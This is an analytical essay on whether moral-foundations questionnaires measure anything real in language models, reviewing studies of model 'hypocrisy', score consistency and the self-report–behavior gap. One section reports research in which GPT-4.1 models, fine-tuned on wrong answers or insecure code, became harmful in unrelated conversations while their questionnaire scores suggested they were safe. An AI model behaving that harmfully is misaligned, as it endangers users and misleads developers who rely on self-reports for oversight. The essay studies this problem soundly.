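Psychologists treat a questionnaire score as more than a record of answers if it meets three conditions. Respondents should get about the same score when researchers reword the items, their scores should correlate with related tests as theory predicts, and the scores should predict what they do in other situations. A test can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. For example, a model that answered 5 to every item would get the same scores however the items were worded, but those scores would be useless for predicting its advice.

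### General values and concrete cases

Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, tested whether models judge particular cases by the values they endorse in general. They gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the MFQ-1 and 68 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes in a single conversation, 100 times with the questionnaire first and 100 with the vignettes first. After removing unusable replies and failed attention checks, they had 189 runs for GPT-4 and 158 for Claude. They also tried Gemini Pro and Llama 2, which gave too few valid answers. All of these models are now obsolete, but the study is still the main source for the claim that models are moral hypocrites.

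Nunes and colleagues use "hypocrisy" to mean a conflict between an abstract value a respondent endorses and their judgment of a concrete case. A person would be a hypocrite in this sense if they called unfairness extremely relevant to right and wrong but saw nothing wrong with an athlete taking a shortcut to win a marathon.

To measure agreement, they used the five questionnaire scores to predict the average wrongness rating for each type of vignette:

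vignette rating = b₀ + b₁ × care + b₂ × fairness + b₃ × loyalty + b₄ × authority + b₅ × purity.

R² is the share of the variation in ratings that such an equation explains. In the 2015 study that introduced the vignettes, R² for people was between 17% and 38%, and the matching questionnaire score was always a significant predictor. R² was between 1% and 6% for GPT-4 and between 4% and 10% for Claude. Five unrelated predictors would explain about 3% by chance in samples of this size. For GPT-4, the matching score was a significant predictor only for loyalty vignettes. Claude's purity score predicted its ratings of every type of vignette, including those about fairness and liberty.

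Nunes and colleagues conclude that both models "behaved as hypocrites". They anticipate the objection that a model cannot pretend to hold a value, and reply that we can judge a model only by its text, so declaring a value and then contradicting it is enough to count as hypocrisy.

That answers the complaint about pretending, but the equations test whether small changes in a model's questionnaire scores from run to run go with changes in its judgments, not hypocrisy as the study defines it. Suppose one model gives every fairness item a 5 and calls cheating extremely wrong in every run. Its principles and judgments agree completely, but the equation has no variation to explain. A second model's fairness score alternates between 4.7 and 4.9, and its rating of how wrong cheating is alternates in step between 1.4 and 1.6 on the 1-to-5 scale. The second model's R² would be 100%, even though it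 is plainly the hypocritical one.

Claude was close to the first case. In the 99 valid runs where the questionnaire came first, it never changed its answer to any of the 30 scored items. Its scores varied only in the other 59 runs, so they could not have predicted much.

The same problem affects the study's measure of consistency within each test, Cronbach's alpha. Averaged over the foundations, alpha for the questionnaire was .81 for GPT-4, .74 for people and only .46 for Claude. Nunes and colleagues point out that Claude's alpha was low partly because its answers were so stable. Because alpha can be lower when a model repeats its answers exactly, it is a poor guide to whether the model's values are consistent.

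A simpler explanation for the weak agreement is that the questionnaire measures general values, while the vignettes measure judgments of single acts. The human results partly support this, since the questionnaire explains at most 38% of the variation in people's vignette ratings. But people's scores on the two tests are related, so a complete lack of connection in models would still need explaining. To test for a connection, researchers would have to compare many models and check whether those with higher loyalty scores also judge disloyalty more harshly.

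"Hypocrisy" is too strong a word for what the study found until someone tests a single model by comparing both of its scores with human averages. A model that scored 1.2 standard deviations above the human average on the loyalty items and 0.8 below it on the loyalty vignettes would have a gap worth investigating.

### Scores and advice in 16 models

In October 2025, Jung and colleagues published the most thorough check so far of whether the MFQ-1 works on language models. They used it alongside two tests of prejudice, the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory and the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale. The sexism test covers hostile beliefs about women and "benevolent" ones, such as the belief that men should cherish and protect women. The 17 models were four sizes of Gemma 3, five Qwen models, three Llama models, two Mistral models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychological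 experiments.

The next table shows how many MFQ-1 answers stayed exactly the same after three changes to the prompt.

| Change | Lowest model | Median model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items reworded | 41% | 63% | 85% |
| Answer options reversed | 40% | 59% | 72% |
| Colon replaced by question mark | 61% | 92% | 97% |

The rewording figures are mostly in the human range, but reversing the options should have changed almost nothing.

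Jung and colleagues used three predictions from research on people to check whether models' scores agreed across related tests. All three rank correlations were in the predicted direction. Models with higher racism scores tended to have higher sexism scores (.47), those with higher authority scores tended to score higher on benevolent sexism (.43), and those with higher fairness scores tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−.37).

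They conclude that the expected relationships exist in models. But with 17 models, a rank correlation has to reach about .49 to be statistically significant on the usual two-sided test, and none of these does. A one-sided test, which is defensible for predictions made in advance, lowers the threshold to about .41, and the first two correlations meet it.

The comparison with behavior used the models' advice on 227 everyday dilemmas. In one, Julia's boss has deliberately left her colleagues out of an event, and she wonders whether to tell them. Advice to keep quiet counts toward authority. GPT-4o judged whether each piece of advice favored the action in question, and agreed with human judges on 88% of a sample of 100. A model's advice score for a foundation is the share of dilemmas in which its advice supported that foundation. The comparison covers 16 models and leaves out Centaur, which did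 not follow the instructions well enough.

| Foundation | Dilemmas | Lowest advice score | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 37 | .44 | .56 | .64 |
| Fairness | 43 | .59 | .65 | .71 |
| Loyalty | 43 | .32 | .37 | .46 |
| Authority | 60 | .23 | .28 | .34 |
| Purity | 44 | .39 | .51 | .57 |

For all five foundations, the correlation between questionnaire score and advice score was negative or only weakly positive. A model that rated obedience highly was therefore not noticeably more likely to tell Julia to respect her boss's decision.

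The prejudice tests were worse at predicting behavior. Models with lower sexism scores tended to use more gender-stereotyped language when writing reference letters, and models with lower racism scores tended to recommend better-off neighborhoods to white users than to Black users. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not.

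Model size may also contribute. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the racial gap in recommendations grew from 0.86 for the smallest model to 3.21 for the largest, while the smallest Gemma model had almost no gap (0.01). A model that has no information about Chicago's neighborhoods and picks at random will, on average, make the same recommendations to every racial group. Larger models may have more information about neighborhoods and also be better at recognizing prejudiced statements, which would produce a negative correlation even if safety training had no effect.

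The result for morality is less conclusive than the paper suggests, mainly because 16 models are so few. The number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r is roughly

n ≈ 3 + (2.8 / z)², where z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)].

Reliably detecting a correlation of .30 would take 85 models. With 16 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about .65 or higher. Even in people, broad personality traits rarely correlate above .20 with a specific behavior, so the study could easily have missed a relationship as strong as the one found in people.

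The models' advice scores are also hard to tell apart. Eleven of the 16 models scored between .49 and .52 on purity, while a single model's score typically varied by .02 to .05 between runs, so the order of those eleven is largely due to chance. Ambiguous advice never counts as supporting a foundation, so a model that hedges gets low advice scores whatever its values.

Some of the coding is debatable too. In one care dilemma, a dog has seriously injured a neighbor's child, and the advice that counts as caring is to have the dog put down. A model that advised sparing the dog out of compassion would lose a point for care, although agreeing that it is wrong to hurt a defenseless animal raises the care score on the MFQ-1. One purity dilemma is about confronting a friend who refuses to shower, which has little to do with chastity.

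This means a moderate relationship between questionnaire scores and advice is still possible. But people who use the scores to describe a model's behavior need positive evidence, and this study provides none.

### Newer evidence on self-reports

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) includes a rare comparison of MFQ-2 scores with measured behavior. The researchers changed the behavior of three GPT-4.1 models by training them further on either wrong trivia answers or insecure code. Such training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. They then trained the models again on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

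At each stage they measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, using 320 provocative prompts, and gave each MFQ-2 item ten times. They rescaled the MFQ-2 scores so that −0.5 means strong agreement with the original model's moral leanings and +0.5 means the opposite.

| Stage | Trivia: harmfulness | Trivia: MFQ-2 | Code: harmfulness | Code: MFQ-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | −0.17 | 0.07 | −0.17 |
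| After harmful training | 0.71 | +0.09 | 0.39 | −0.29 |
| After corrective training | 0.43 | −0.30 | 0.24 | −0.12 |

The trivia models' MFQ-2 scores worsened after the harmful training, as they should have. But after the corrective training, their scores were better than the original models' scores, even though the models were still six times as harmful. The code models' scores improved after the harmful training and worsened after the corrective training, the opposite of what should have happened. A developer who relied on the MFQ-2 would have judged the harmful code models slightly safer than the originals.

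Vaugrante and colleagues blame ambiguous questionnaire items. The code models also often replied with code or other irrelevant text, which may have distorted their scores.

More direct questions predicted behavior much better. When the researchers had the models rate themselves as harmless or harmful, for example, the ratings correlated at .79 with measured harmfulness across 15 model versions. The MFQ-2's failure therefore doesn't show that models' descriptions of themselves are always uninformative. Its items may cover the wrong things, since none of them is about whether the respondent would, for example, help someone forge a diploma.

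Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested the effect of specific questions more systematically. They compared questions about one particular behavior with the Big Five, a broad personality test, rather than with the MFQ. A broad item describes the respondent as cautious, while a specific one says the respondent intends to flip cards carefully in a particular card game. They gave both kinds of questions to 11 models, varied the temperature and instructions, and measured their behavior in four tasks.

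Big Five scores predicted essentially nothing about behavior. The table shows the correlations for the specific questions when the task followed in the same conversation and when it was in a separate one.

| Behavior | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Going along with others' opinions | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | .22 | .12 |
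| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

Within the same conversation, a model can read its earlier answers, which may influence what it does next, an effect Kocielnik and colleagues call priming. A correlation that persists in separate conversations more likely has a common cause, such as training that shaped both the answers and the behavior. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive overall correlation in separate conversations. The negative correlation for implicit bias was stable. Models relied more on stereotypes in settings where they expressed a stronger intention to avoid them.

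Assigning personas made the models' self-descriptions more stable, but did not bring their behavior into line with them. A persona that raises a model's loyalty score may therefore leave its advice about loyalty unchanged. (Abdulhai and colleagues' donation experiment, in which a persona-like sentence did change behavior, put the sentence in the same prompt as the task.)

The MFQ is broad, like the Big Five, so these results give little reason to expect its scores to predict a particular decision. Writing better items for models may not solve this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) presents a 100-item questionnaire based on how models actually differ. The models' self-descriptions still did not track their behavior, except for how wordy they were.

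It also found a problem with using a model as the judge. Models' ratings of their own responsiveness correlated at .53 with other models' ratings of them, but at only .18 with people's ratings. Researchers who relied on model judges would have thought the questionnaire worked much better than it did. The same could happen in a study of moral advice, and checking the judge's overall agreement with people, as Jung and colleagues did, would not necessarily reveal the problem.

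Questionnaire scores are also harder to use for prediction if a model's choices follow no fixed order of priorities. *Do large language models rank moral values?* had five models repeatedly choose the worse of two moral violations. Some models judged A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. No set of scores can reproduce that pattern, because A would have to score higher than itself. Even allowing for some randomness, the study found that the models' choices often fit no ranking, though a questionnaire would still give such models a coherent-looking set of scores.

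*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used a dictionary to count words related to each moral foundation in models' reasoning. The mix of foundations was nearly the same when models reasoned about what is right as when they reasoned about their own decisions. This similarity does not show whether a questionnaire score would have predicted the decisions.

### Imitation and the meaning of "describes me"

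A language model has no country, so its rating of the MFQ-1 item about being proud of one's country's history cannot be a report of its own pride. The MFQ-2 relies even more on self-description, with items such as one about feeling pain when someone ignores another person's needs.

When a person rates that item, the rating can usually be right or wrong about something, such as how they felt the last time they walked past someone begging. It is unclear what would make a 4 more accurate than a 2 for a model. The model's answer can also be explained without any moral trait. Models learn from huge amounts of text in which people describe themselves, and can produce the rating that a plausible respondent would give. Chat training then teaches them which self-descriptions their developers prefer.

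This explanation fits much of the evidence. A model that imitates respondents would answer related items alike because such statements appear together in its training text. Nunes and colleagues offer this as a possible reason for the consistency they found within each test. The model's answers would also shift with the persona in the prompt. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research on "moral mimicry," in which models adapted their moral justifications to the prompter's apparent identity. Finally, the answers need not be connected to what the model does when nobody is asking it to describe itself.

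Defenders of the questionnaires can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a stable pattern is worth measuring if it predicts behavior, whatever produces it. A model that consistently imitates someone who respects authority may also tell employees to obey their bosses, and a company about to deploy it would want to know that. The GPT-4.1 experiment supports this argument. The models' self-ratings tracked their harmful behavior, although Vaugrante and colleagues concede that the models may have learned to describe themselves as harmful without any real introspection.

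Research on models' internals does not settle the dispute. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect six moral categories in models' internal activations, and found distinct but related patterns. A model therefore represents care and purity as different things. But it needs both concepts to write convincing dialogue for a nun or a criminal, so having them doesn't show that it favors either. The study found no sign of the individualizing and binding groups, although its test could hardly have detected them. There are only ten ways to divide six categories into two groups of three, so the p-value could not fall below .10.

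The defenders are right in principle, but their reply depends on MFQ scores predicting what models do, which has not yet been shown. Their reply also sets aside the ordinary meaning of the answers. On this view, a 5 on the item about pain is no evidence that the model feels anything, and is useful only if models that answer 5 behave differently from those that answer 2.

Researchers can avoid the dispute by using the foundations as labels for text. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) uses the six MFQ-2 categories to identify which considerations appear in dilemmas and in models' reasons, and explicitly does not claim to measure human traits.

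### Why human validation does not transfer

The evidence that the MFQ works in people comes largely from how people differ. For example, purity scores correlate with religiosity because people with religious upbringings tend both to endorse chastity and to attend services. Models have no upbringing and differ instead in size, training text and their developers' preferences. There is no reason to assume that these differences produce the same correlations between answers. Jung and colleagues cite two studies of personality tests in which the factors in models' answers were arbitrary and did not match the human ones.

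Validating a questionnaire on models would have to start by defining the population. Repeated runs of one model are not a suitable population, as the problems with the hypocrisy study show. Personas can create variation, but a questionnaire that distinguishes GPT-4o playing a priest from GPT-4o playing a punk may not distinguish GPT-4o from Gemma. A questionnaire meant for comparing models therefore has to be validated on a population of different models.

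Such a study would need at least 85 models to detect a correlation of .30, and more in practice, because models from the same company are not independent. The 16 models in the advice study come from only five families. To address this, researchers could estimate the relationship between scores and behavior in some families and test its predictions on the others.

Researchers would then have to repeat the checks that psychologists ran on people, including whether the items form the expected factors and work the same way in different model families. They should measure behavior in conversations separate from the questionnaire, cover many situations for each foundation, and have people judge at least a large sample of the behavior. The scores should also predict behavior better than simpler information does, such as a model's size or its tendency to agree with any statement.

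### What the MFQ-2 repairs and what it leaves

The MFQ-2 fixes some problems that make prediction difficult. It drops the relevance ratings, which imply little about behavior. Its care items correlate more strongly with one another in people, so there is less noise to hide a real relationship between scores and behavior. Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality helps most, because the two principles often support opposite actions and a single fairness score could not predict which one a model would choose.

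The MFQ-2 keeps the one-directional scoring and the loyalty items about one's country. Its emphasis on feelings and on what "describes me" probably makes a model's answers depend even more on its chat training. The results from the GPT-4.1 models also give no sign that the revision solves the problem of predicting behavior.

The MFQ-2 makes a more precise test possible because it splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Researchers could ask many models to advise a manager who has $10,000 in bonuses for a team whose members worked very different hours. Models with high equality scores should recommend more even shares, and models with high proportionality scores should tie bonuses more closely to hours worked. If this pattern held over dozens of such cases, it would be evidence that the two scores predict differences in behavior that the old fairness score could not.
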